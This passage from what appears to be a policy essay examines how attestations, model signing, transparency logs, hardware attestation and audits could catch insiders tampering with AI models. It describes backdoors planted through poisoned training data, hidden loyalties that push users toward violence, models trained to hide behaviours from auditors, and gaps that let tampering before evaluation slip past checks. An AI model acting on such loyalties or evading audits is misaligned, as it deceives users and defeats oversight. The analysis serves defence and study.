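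But the settlements above all concern ordinary security failings, which many employees could have seen, and none involved a secret change to a product. A whistleblower would need evidence that the company's statement was false, and if a model has a hidden loyalty, the only people with that evidence may be those who put the loyalty there. The False Claims Act also requires a false claim for government money, so the evaluator would have no case under it if Larkspur sold the altered model only to private customers.

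## The case for records that an outsider can check

The government can ask a supplier for evidence and check it, rather than wait for a whistleblower to reveal that the supplier's statement is false. The attestation form never required this. The argument for such checks is that an insider can write a false record as easily as a true one, so a record constrains insiders only if somebody they don't control can compare it with something else. The Biden administration came to distrust unchecked statements from software suppliers, and in its final days ordered a system for checking them.

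### The validation scheme in Executive Order 14144

Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on 16 January 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), gives the reason in section 2(b). Some suppliers had committed to cybersecurity practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software". The government wanted more assurance that suppliers were doing what they had attested to, and the order set out how to get it:

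1. Within 30 days, OMB would recommend new contract language to the FAR Council. Suppliers would have to send CISA a machine-readable attestation, "high-level artifacts" to support it, and a list of their civilian agency customers. Artifacts are records that show compliance, such as an SBOM.
2. The FAR Council would have 120 days to review the recommendations and take steps to amend the purchasing regulation.
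3. Within 30 days of an amendment, CISA would set up a programme to check that every form was complete. It would also continuously validate a sample of the complete forms against the artifacts.
4. If a form or its artifacts fell short, CISA would notify the supplier and the agency, and the supplier could respond.
5. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the supplier and the software version. The order encouraged the Director to refer failures to the Attorney General.

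Sampling would have made a dishonest supplier more likely to be caught, and private customers would have seen any published failure. But CISA would have compared the supplier's statement with the supplier's own documents, without necessarily examining the software. Anyone who controlled those documents could have made them match the statement.

Trump struck section 2(b) on 6 June 2025, in Executive Order 14306. If OMB had used its full 30 days, the FAR Council's deadline would have fallen on 15 June. OMB doesn't appear to have published any recommendations. Leiserson (2025), in *F5, SolarWinds, and the Lethargy of the FAR Council*, reports that by December 2025 the council had not issued even a draft of the basic attestation rule. Since May 2024, its staff had been working on problems that OMB found in the unpublished draft. CISA's sampling never began because it depended on an amendment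 to the regulation.

CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024) announced a repository for this evidence on 18 March 2024, and suppliers could upload supporting artifacts as well as attestation forms. Agencies used it unevenly, and the Department of Transportation told its suppliers not to send their forms there. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, CISA had no official role in validating what it received. That left validation to individual agencies, and Leiserson reports that several inspectors general found deficiencies in how agencies collected and reviewed the forms. Those findings don't show whether the suppliers' statements were true.

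The repository would have been of little use for outside checking anyway, because CISA kept it closed to the public. According to *RSAA and Transparency Service Considerations*, a set of slides by an enthusiast for transparency standards, the repository also had no verifiable link between a document and its uploader's identity.

### A checkable release in five steps

An outsider can check something more definite about an AI model than about a supplier's general practices, namely whether the weights in use are the weights that evaluators tested. A full procedure would have five steps:

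1. An evaluator from outside the company hashes the checkpoint it tests.
2. The evaluator enters the hash in a log that the developer can't rewrite.
3. Several people sign the hash to approve the release.
4. The servers that run the model produce hardware attestations. A hardware attestation is cryptographic evidence from a processor about which software or weights it has loaded.
5. An auditor compares the hashes from the evaluator, the approvers and the servers.

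The evaluator has to compute the hash from the weights it tests, because a hash supplied by the developer might belong to a different file. But developers are reluctant to hand over weights, and evaluators are reluctant to hand over test questions that a developer could train on. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around both problems. The test runs inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't normally read. The developer loads encrypted weights and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The enclave then issues a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the weights and the tests. This record would link the test result to the model's hash, a link that the G7's list for AI BOMs lacks.

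A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't change unnoticed, as long as outsiders watch it. Software combines the hashes of all the entries into one short value, and outsiders called witnesses keep copies of that value. If the operator altered an old entry, the log would no longer match those copies. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has a log of this kind called Rekor. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, agrees that Sigstore depends on a central log but doesn't consider this a major problem, because outside monitors and witnesses watch it.

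Model signing is the most widely used of these techniques. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a model, including its weights and configuration, and signs the list. Changing any file makes verification fail.

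The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publication. The signature therefore lets customers detect later changes, but not changes made during packaging. Maruseac, a Google engineer, recommends signing a model at training and verifying it at every use. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

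A company's signature also doesn't show how many people agreed to the release. Larkspur could configure its release system to reject any file without signatures from two departments. This would be a form of multi-party authorisation, which NIST only suggests in its AI profile.

Hardware attestation can help customers check what is running when they use a model over the internet and have no signed file to verify. When an enclave starts, the processor measures the software it is loading and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer controls. But servers load the model's weights later, so a basic report doesn't cover them.

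Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, solves this by putting a hash of the weights in the enclave's startup instructions, which the processor's report does cover. The operating system checks each small block of the weights against that hash as it reads the block from disk, and returns an error if it doesn't match. The user's own software can check the report with every request. Anyone can independently compute the expected hash for a public model, and users of a private model can still see whether they are getting the same model each time.

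Cohere, which develops its own language models, also offers a service with hardware attestation. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the company itself among the parties that customers don't have to trust. Cohere checks the attestation reports using services run by Intel and NVIDIA, which make the processors.

*Confidential Inference Paper*, by the frontier developer Anthropic and the security company Irregular, covers ways to protect both model weights and users' data while a model runs. Irregular calls it foundational work. The paper is a design study and does not describe a working service.

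**Comparing the values.** The auditor looks up the evaluator's hash, checks the approvers' signatures and reads the attestations from the servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for frontier developers. From the second level up, auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. At the second level, they would do this without special hardware, using statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's answers. This should catch the substitution of a very different model, but it would probably be less reliable against a small amount of extra training that changes the model's behaviour only in rare situations.

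| Part of the procedure | In use | Prototype, pilot or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing tied to a hash | None found at a frontier developer | Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, on a small open model |
| Transparency log | Sigstore, mainly for open-source software | Schnabl and colleagues' log of audit results |
| Model signing | NVIDIA, for its own models in NGC | Automatic signing on Kaggle |
| Hardware attestation of a running model | Tinfoil and Cohere | Anthropic and Irregular's design study |
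| Auditor's comparison of tested and deployed models | None found at a frontier developer | Brundage and colleagues' second audit level |

No frontier developer appears to have combined all five steps for a released model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, estimates that the technology for proving that a company trained, evaluated and deployed the same model is "very close" to ready, at one to four years away.

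### Detecting the swap at Larkspur

In the earlier example, an engineer swapped Heron 2 after its evaluation. Suppose that Larkspur had been using the five steps at the time and also offered the model over the internet.

| Day | What happens | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | An outside evaluator tests the checkpoint and logs its hash | 7c1e…a904 |
| Tuesday afternoon | Approvers from two departments sign the logged hash | 7c1e…a904 |
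| Tuesday night | The engineer trains the model further and overwrites the file | Changes to d35b…06f2 |
| Wednesday | Larkspur's software packages the file and generates the AI BOM | d35b…06f2 |
| Thursday | Servers load the weights and produce hardware attestations | d35b…06f2 |

Larkspur should catch the swap on Wednesday, when its release system finds that the approvers signed a different hash. If the engineer has disabled that check, a customer who downloads the weights can compute their hash and see that it isn't in the log. On Thursday, the auditor can see the same mismatch in the servers' attestations. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the altered model would never answer a user, because the enclave stops if the weights don't match the audited hash.

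The engineer can't fix the mismatch by editing Larkspur's files, because Monday's entry is in a log that somebody else runs. A group that controls release could approve the new hash itself, but the evaluator's entry would still show 7c1e…a904.

A harmless late fix would cause the same mismatch, so Larkspur would need a firm rule that the model must go back to the evaluator after any change made since testing. If staff could excuse a mismatch with a note about a bug fix, the engineer could do the same.

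### Limits of comparing hashes

If Larkspur compresses Heron 2 for its servers, the new file might have the hash 4be8…5d13, which matches neither the tested file nor the altered one. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues run the compression inside an enclave, which hashes the model before and after and publishes a signed record linking the two hashes. An auditor who finds 4be8…5d13 on a server can use that record to trace it back to 7c1e…a904.

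The record shows where the compressed model came from, but that model may behave differently from the original. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiments, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while a version with more precise numbers scored 58.9%. The compressed model also had less room for text, which explains part of the gap. Evaluators would learn more by testing the version users will get, though a developer may run several versions on different hardware.

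Developers can change a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or load adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the main model. Either change could alter how the model treats a particular person without changing the hash of the main weights.

Two recent designs also cover these parts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the main weights and the adapter together, and includes the system prompt in the attestation for each answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) is about a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. The agency signs a list of approved hashes for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them, and puts the list in a transparency log. An independent verifier then compares the list with the hardware's report.

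An agency that scores grants can fix its prompt in advance, but a frontier developer may change its prompts often, and its business customers write prompts too. The developer's auditor would need a log of every change the developer made, and would have to read the new prompts, since a hash shows only that a prompt has changed. Changes to filters and other software around the model would also have to be logged and reviewed.

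A hardware attestation describes only the machine that produced it. If Larkspur ran Heron 2 on 1,000 servers and gave the auditor reports from 900, the auditor would know nothing about the other 100. Users get better coverage if their software requires a valid report with each request, as Tinfoil's does. For models that a company uses only internally, Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, or tracking the company's computing power to find undisclosed training or use. They consider it technically difficult.

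Even with every server covered, comparing hashes would not reveal a hidden loyalty that the engineer had trained in before Monday's test.

### Who controls the keys, the log and the auditor

The procedure depends on an insider being unable to control every source of evidence. If Larkspur ran the log and all its witnesses, it could replace Monday's entry. If one manager could use both approvers' keys, the two signatures would represent one person's decision. Splitting these powers inside the company helps protect against a lone employee, but outsiders must hold at least some of these powers to protect against the company's leadership.

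Hardware attestation also has weak points that a developer's own staff might exploit. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that its protections don't cover physical attacks, a malicious software image supplied by the model's owner, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system. Someone independent therefore has to inspect the software inside the enclave and publish its approved hash. Otherwise, the processor will correctly attest to a program that nobody outside the company has read.

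The processor's manufacturer also has to be trustworthy. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, so they had to trust Amazon. They suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that each party can choose which result to believe, but secret weights or tests could then leak from more places. Cohere points out that some of the low-level software in its service is closed-source, so customers can confirm its version but can't examine it. MIRI's researchers are unsure whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough for international agreements or whether new ones are needed.

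The auditor's position may be the hardest to protect, because a developer can influence an auditor without touching any key. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Even if payment doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect a critical report to cost it future work or access. They recommend several protections:

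- limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and eventually payment by someone other than the audited company;
- waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers;
- test environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the tests;
- an unfavourable finding when a company refuses access without good reason.

The unfavourable finding matters most for hash comparison. Without it, Larkspur's leaders could respond to a mismatch by ending the auditor's access and calling the audit incomplete. The public would also need to hear about the finding, and publication is already contested. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report about a dispute over which parts of independent reviews of AI companies are made public. Biden's order would have settled the equivalent question for software by assigning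 publication to a government official.

### Secrecy and cost

Developers can object that outside checks endanger their most valuable secrets. Model weights are worth stealing, and an auditor with a copy is one more target. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that deep access could lead to leaks, theft or sabotage, and that information might pass between companies that share an auditor. They propose methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. In corporate mergers, "clean teams" read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

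The objection is much weaker against comparing hashes. Nobody can reconstruct weights from a hash, and an evaluator can test a model in an enclave without being able to copy it. OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit, has tried this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. A public log does disclose when a developer had a model tested, which competitors might find useful. Leaving the model's name out of the entry until release day would reduce that problem.

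Hashing a model takes little time or storage, but checking it slows loading considerably. Tinfoil packaged and hashed a 554-gigabyte model in under 14 minutes, and the data for checking it took up less than 1% extra storage. Loading a model took about 80% longer with the checks, but this normally happens once, when a server starts, and afterwards the model answers at full speed.

Running a whole evaluation in an enclave has been much more expensive. Schnabl and colleagues had to use ordinary processors because Amazon's enclaves didn't support graphics chips, which run AI models far faster.

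| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Most of the extra cost came from the slow processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. That might be acceptable for a test that a developer runs once per release, but not for every answer to a user. Purely mathematical proofs of which model produced an answer would not need enclaves, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

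Auditors' time costs money too. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their first level and $1 million or more at the second. The top two levels, which involve continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would be 2% of Larkspur's $50 million government contract, and one audit could serve all its customers. A small developer would find the same bill harder to pay.

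Companies may fear liability more than paperwork. James Lewis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the "real burden" of the software attestation form was suppliers' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security. Outside checks would add to that fear by making it easier to prove a statement false, but a company whose statements are true would have less to worry about.

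Developers also have their own reasons to pay for part of the system. A forum post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, argues that enclaves would protect a developer's weights from thieves and its users' questions from everyone, including the developer. If companies adopt enclaves for those reasons, hardware attestation will cost little extra. But a company could get both benefits without letting an outside evaluator log the hash of the tested model, so a buyer or a regulator would probably have to ask for that.

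## Which kinds of insider tampering each record would catch

An outside hash check would catch the engineer at Larkspur because the engineer changed the weights after the evaluator had tested them. An insider who can choose when to tamper could evade this check by altering the training data weeks before the test or the model's instructions months after release.

A record constrains insiders only if it covers what they change, and the three views of supply-chain rules differ on what the records cover. If the rules only record existing practice, they cover procedures, and an insider who follows procedure can tamper with little risk. If signatures work through liability, they cover whatever the signed statement mentions. Outside checks cover the files that an outsider can compare.

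### The concern about hidden loyalties

Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that AI systems could replace many of these people, and treated AI systems' hidden loyalties to the heads of institutions as a key risk factor. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a likely way to create a hidden loyalty, which is to plant examples in an advanced model's training data so that the model helps the attacker take power.

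Most of this literature uses the term "secret loyalty". *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* applies it only if somebody caused the loyalty intentionally and nobody disclosed it to operators, auditors or users. A model with a narrow loyalty might wait for a password and then insert one particular flaw into a program. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and use its own judgement about how to help whoever it is loyal to. Researchers have built narrow versions, but it is not yet known whether current methods can produce broad ones.

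Secrecy matters because people can argue about a loyalty they know about. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that a developer wrote into its published rules for a model.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider foreign governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, though a government may recruit an insider. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights, and their actions attract less attention.

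### Before evaluation

An insider might add examples to the fine-tuning data, adjust the reward model or run an extra training session. The evaluator then tests and hashes a model that is already altered, so every later hash check passes.

An AI BOM helps only if the insider plants examples in a listed dataset after somebody has recorded its hash. If the insider does so before then, the recorded hash already covers the planted examples.

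An extra, unapproved training session at Larkspur would make a signed statement that two people had approved every dataset and training run false. A careful signatory might discover the session by comparing the approvals with the logs of Larkspur's computers. A signed statement that covered only testing and approval would still be true. Checking approvals against logs works fairly well against a lone employee. A group that controls release would need a member or an accomplice with access to training, but leaders could approve the run themselves.

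Outside hash checks can't easily cover training because, as Banerjee and Aarne explain, the weights change too often to provide a stable value to check against. They suggest recording each step, possibly with the weights, the data and the random seeds, but expect storage to become a bottleneck. If Heron 2, with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, took 100,000 training steps, saving the weights at every step would fill 80 petabytes. Saving them every thousand steps would take an affordable 80 terabytes and would at least narrow down when a change happened.

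Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits to the weights than about planted training data. Developers routinely log a model's error rate at each checkpoint, and random damage to the weights shows up as a sudden jump, but planted data does not.

### Between evaluation and release

The records are most effective against model swaps like the one at Larkspur. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints, verified at each stage, the most promising defence against swapped models. The outside evaluator's log would expose even a swap ordered by the company's leaders, as long as the auditor kept access to the servers.

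Leaders rarely need to take that risk, since they can have the model altered before the evaluator sees it. But the check then means that the altered model must go through the evaluator's tests, and the protection depends on how good those tests are.

### After release: the changes to Grok

After a model is released, insiders can change its system prompt or an adapter without touching the main weights. xAI twice blamed odd behaviour by its chatbot, Grok, on an unauthorised prompt change.

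In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a rogue employee for pushing an unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, and Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said the new instruction directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. xAI also said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident."

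xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add checks on employees' ability to modify them. Engadget also reports a promise of a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the person was a junior engineer or somebody the reviewers would have hesitated to question.

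Neither an AI BOM nor a hash of the weights would have shown either change. A signed statement that a second person reviewed every prompt change would have become false, possibly without the signer knowing. Only a check that covered the prompt would have detected the edit.

Publishing prompts is a partial version of that check. Readers can compare each version with the last, but they have to trust that xAI's servers use the published text. Hardware attestation that covers the prompt would let them verify this. Even then, readers might not recognize a malicious prompt. Banerjee and Aarne point out that it could contain the password for a backdoor, so an insider could plant the backdoor before evaluation and activate it months later by adding an ordinary-looking phrase to the prompt.

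In another episode, in July 2025, users found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model identifying its maker. If that is right, no approval record could have mentioned the behaviour, because nobody had approved it.

### The three moments compared

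Each judgement in the table applies to the record as a developer would normally produce it. "Hash check" means that an outsider compares the tested weights with the weights in use.

| Moment | Record | Lone employee | Group that controls release | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evaluation | AI BOM | Sometimes, if the hash of a listed dataset changes | Rarely: members can fill in the entries | No: leaders decide what to list |
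| Before evaluation | Signed statement | Sometimes, if it covers training runs and the signer checks | Sometimes, if people outside the group approve training | No, if leaders approved the run |
| Before evaluation | Hash check | No | No | No |
| Between evaluation and release | AI BOM | Yes, if someone kept the earlier version | Rarely: members can enter the new hash in both places | Rarely |
| Between evaluation and release | Signed statement | Only if the signer compares the hashes | Creates a false statement that others may expose | Creates a knowingly false statement, if the wording is specific |
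| Between evaluation and release | Hash check | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless leaders shut the auditor out |
| After release | AI BOM | No, unless it lists prompts and adapters | No | No |
| After release | Signed statement | Only if it covers later changes and someone checks | May deter, if it covers later changes | Little: leaders can authorise the change |
| After release | Hash check | Only if it covers prompts and adapters | Same | Same, and only while the auditor has access |

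The three "No" entries for hash checks before evaluation are the most serious gap. If an insider has trained a hidden loyalty into the model by then, reviewers can find it only by examining the training data or the model itself.

### How little data an insider needs

Experiments in 2024 showed that backdoors can survive safety training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

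A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 reliably worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, so an insider who acts early may lose some of the effect.

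Tampering early in training can last into the finished model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed small models from pretraining until they became agents that carry out tasks on a computer. It tested two ways of writing the planted data, and the backdoor survived clean later training with one of them. That backdoor hardly showed after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged when honest fine-tuning taught that format, so someone who tested only the early checkpoint could have approved the model.

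Training a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is much simpler than training it to be loyal to a person. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained both kinds of behaviour into the same model. A fixed response to a fixed phrase needed fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed a file of about 60,000 conversations, which is harder to hide from colleagues.

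### How often auditors find a hidden loyalty

Lamerton and Roger built loyalty to a particular politician into versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. All three encouraged action in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

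The audits were black-box, so auditors could prompt the models and read their output but not look inside. Five techniques, with 30 answers per technique for each model, found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician was involved, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, the best result on any model was 17%.

Petri, an automated auditing agent, did no better without the name. Given the name and the trigger conditions, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 audits of each model. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before anyone had trained it to be loyal, so an auditor could easily have flagged a model that nobody had tampered with.

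Auditors could test possible beneficiaries one at a time, comparing each with similar people. Checking 100 possible beneficiaries against 50 possible triggers, with 20 audits for each pair, would require 100,000 audits. Limiting the list to people with a motive, such as the developer's own executives, would cut that number considerably.

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones and had a language model rate 100 random examples from each mixture. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, the model gave its highest concern rating to seven conversations, five of which were planted. When about 3% was poisoned, it picked out three, one of which was planted. These numbers are small, but a single suspicious conversation can be enough to start an investigation.

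The method works only if a large enough share of the examples is poisoned. If one example in a thousand is planted, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing any. An insider can also disguise the examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack.

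*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to confess. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

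| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

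How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and then received training that penalised confessions. A competent insider would presumably choose the second method.

One behaviour resembled loyalty to the developer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When a helper got the model to write the user's side, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions.

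Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, as their investigator, and a stronger model might well do better now. Three of four human teams in a 2025 exercise found a model's hidden objective, but in another exercise that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (late 2026) is more encouraging for auditors with deeper access to the model. It brought out hidden behaviours by briefly training a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. The auditor didn't need to know what triggered the behaviours, but nobody has yet compared the method thoroughly with others.

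*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looked for the task that an attacker had poisoned in 108 fine-tuned models. Measurements of the models' internal activity always placed the right task among the top three suspects, but only when the auditor also had cleanly fine-tuned models for comparison. Some tasks also ranked high after clean training. An outside auditor of a frontier model would seldom have a clean version to compare it with. Saved checkpoints and training data would at least give the auditor the model from before the suspicious stage and the material to train a clean version.

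The models in these experiments are small compared with frontier models, and researchers trained each one briefly to show a single behaviour, which may make it easier to find than something an insider built up gradually. So even when the hash matches, there is a large chance that an auditor will miss a model's loyalty, especially to a person nobody thought to ask about.

### When leadership authorises the change

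Suppose Larkspur's chief executive asks a small team to add 60,000 conversations to Heron 3's fine-tuning data, presenting this as a project to improve its answers about politics. The AI BOM lists the dataset as synthetic conversations on political topics. Two departments approve the release, an outside evaluator tests it, and the hashes match all the way to the servers. The model now favours the chief executive's political allies, even though every record is accurate.

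Provenance records show only where a model came from. If the people entitled to decide what goes into the model choose to insert a loyalty, accurate records will trace it to a properly authorised decision. The law may not help either. Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has yet tested whether American computer-fraud law covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

Better wording would remove part of the problem. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that deployment logs record the model's intended behaviour, who approved it and what testing took place. A release attestation could also state that nobody at the company had knowingly trained or instructed the model to favour an undisclosed person or group. The chief executive would then have to disclose the loyalty or become liable for signing a false statement, though a false statement would still leave the loyalty hidden.

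A stronger reply from supporters of records is that a leader can't write the conversations, run the training, review the data and sign the approvals alone. If each person who understood the plan had an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it, everyone would go along 73% of the time in a group of three, 35% in a group of ten and 12% in a group of 20.

Those figures make the reply look stronger than it is, because leaders choose whom to ask, and people who see their colleagues comply are more likely to comply too. The figures also count only people who know what is going on. A head of security who signs that the servers were properly locked learns nothing about the training data and has nothing to report. Extra signatories help most when each has to examine something the leader needs to hide. For Heron 3, a reviewer outside the project would read a random sample of the new conversations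 and sign that they matched their stated purpose.

AI could also reduce the number of people involved. Banerjee and Aarne note that many developers aim to automate AI research with their own models. A leader with access to a capable, obedient research model might have it write the training data and run the training, so that people handled only the approvals. The approvals, and a log of the instructions that leaders give to such models, would then matter more.

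When a developer must retain records, insiders who tamper with a model have to keep their secret for longer. If Larkspur deletes the training data after release, a reviewer who becomes suspicious a year later can offer only their memory. If Larkspur must keep the data and checkpoints, the reviewer can direct an investigator to a particular file, and the investigator can use detection methods that didn't exist when the model was trained. Because leaders could order the files deleted, an outsider should hold their hashes, so that a missing or altered file would itself be evidence.

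Access rules can make it harder for insiders to keep the group involved in tampering small. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends zero-trust governance of the training pipeline for everyone, including executives. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, and nobody gets access because of their rank. An executive who wanted an exception would have to ask someone for it, and the request would be recorded.

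### Tests that would settle the disagreement

Existing experiments test whether auditors can find a hidden behaviour in a model. Nobody appears to have measured how much a developer's records improve the auditors' chances, though that is the main question for anyone designing a rule.

Researchers could take several dozen models, leave some clean and plant harmless loyalties in the others, such as a preference for a fictional politician. They would tamper with some of the altered models before evaluation, swap others in afterwards and change the prompts of the rest. One group of auditors would receive only the finished models. A second would also get the AI BOMs and signed statements, and a third would get all of that plus the retained data, checkpoints and outside hash logs. If the records raised the detection rate from 20% to 60%, about two dozen altered models per group would probably be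 enough to detect the difference. Researchers would use the clean models to measure how often auditors raised false alarms.

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to organise exercises in which intelligence-agency teams test developers' security and private companies try to poison frontier models. A frontier developer could run a smaller version on its own release process. Such exercises would show how well the process resists outsiders and, if the attackers received employee accounts, lone insiders.

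Authorised tampering needs a different test, one that measures how employees respond. With the board's agreement, an executive could request an unexplained training run on data that favours that executive in an obvious but harmless way. Staff would have agreed beforehand to occasional unannounced exercises, as they do with fake phishing emails. An outside auditor would hold the plan and make sure the model never reached users. The auditor would record how many people had to take part, how many opened the data, how many objected, and whether anyone reported the request outside the chain of command.

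Repeating the exercise with more signatories, or with a rule that reviewers must read the data, would show whether either change makes a difference. An eleventh signature would probably not help if ten people had already approved the run without looking at the data.

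## Whether such rules would reach frontier AI developers

Retained training data and outside hash checks help only if a developer has to provide them. A developer might do so voluntarily, but a leader with something to hide could end the arrangement. Liability for a false statement also requires a contract or law that the statement would violate. Who issues the rules matters if they do more than record existing practice.

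### What a government buyer can reach

Suppose an AI developer, Larkspur, has three models. It sells agencies access to Heron 2, gives away the weights of a smaller model, and keeps its most capable model for its own researchers, who use it to write code and generate training data. A purchasing rule like the one for software would cover Heron 2. An agency could download the free model without asking Larkspur for an attestation, because the software attestation form excluded freely obtained software. The rule would not cover the research model either, because nobody buys it.

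The research model may be the most dangerous one to leave out. An insider who altered it could use it to plant examples in the data for Heron 3, which Larkspur would then sell. A purchasing rule could address this risk by requiring suppliers to name every model used to build the product and keep the same records for each.

A purchasing rule can also protect people who have no government contract. If a developer serves the same model weights to agencies and private customers, one check of those weights covers both groups. But a developer can build a separate version for the government, and the software attestation form let a supplier sign for a single product, so a similar rule for AI could leave the private version unchecked.

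The government's leverage over developers depends on how easily each side could do without the other. Larkspur could turn down a $50 million contract if it earned billions elsewhere. Agencies have few frontier developers to choose from, which makes waivers tempting. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided that Anthropic's model, Claude, was a significant supply-chain risk, but it allowed up to 180 days to remove the model, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the resulting court ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny.

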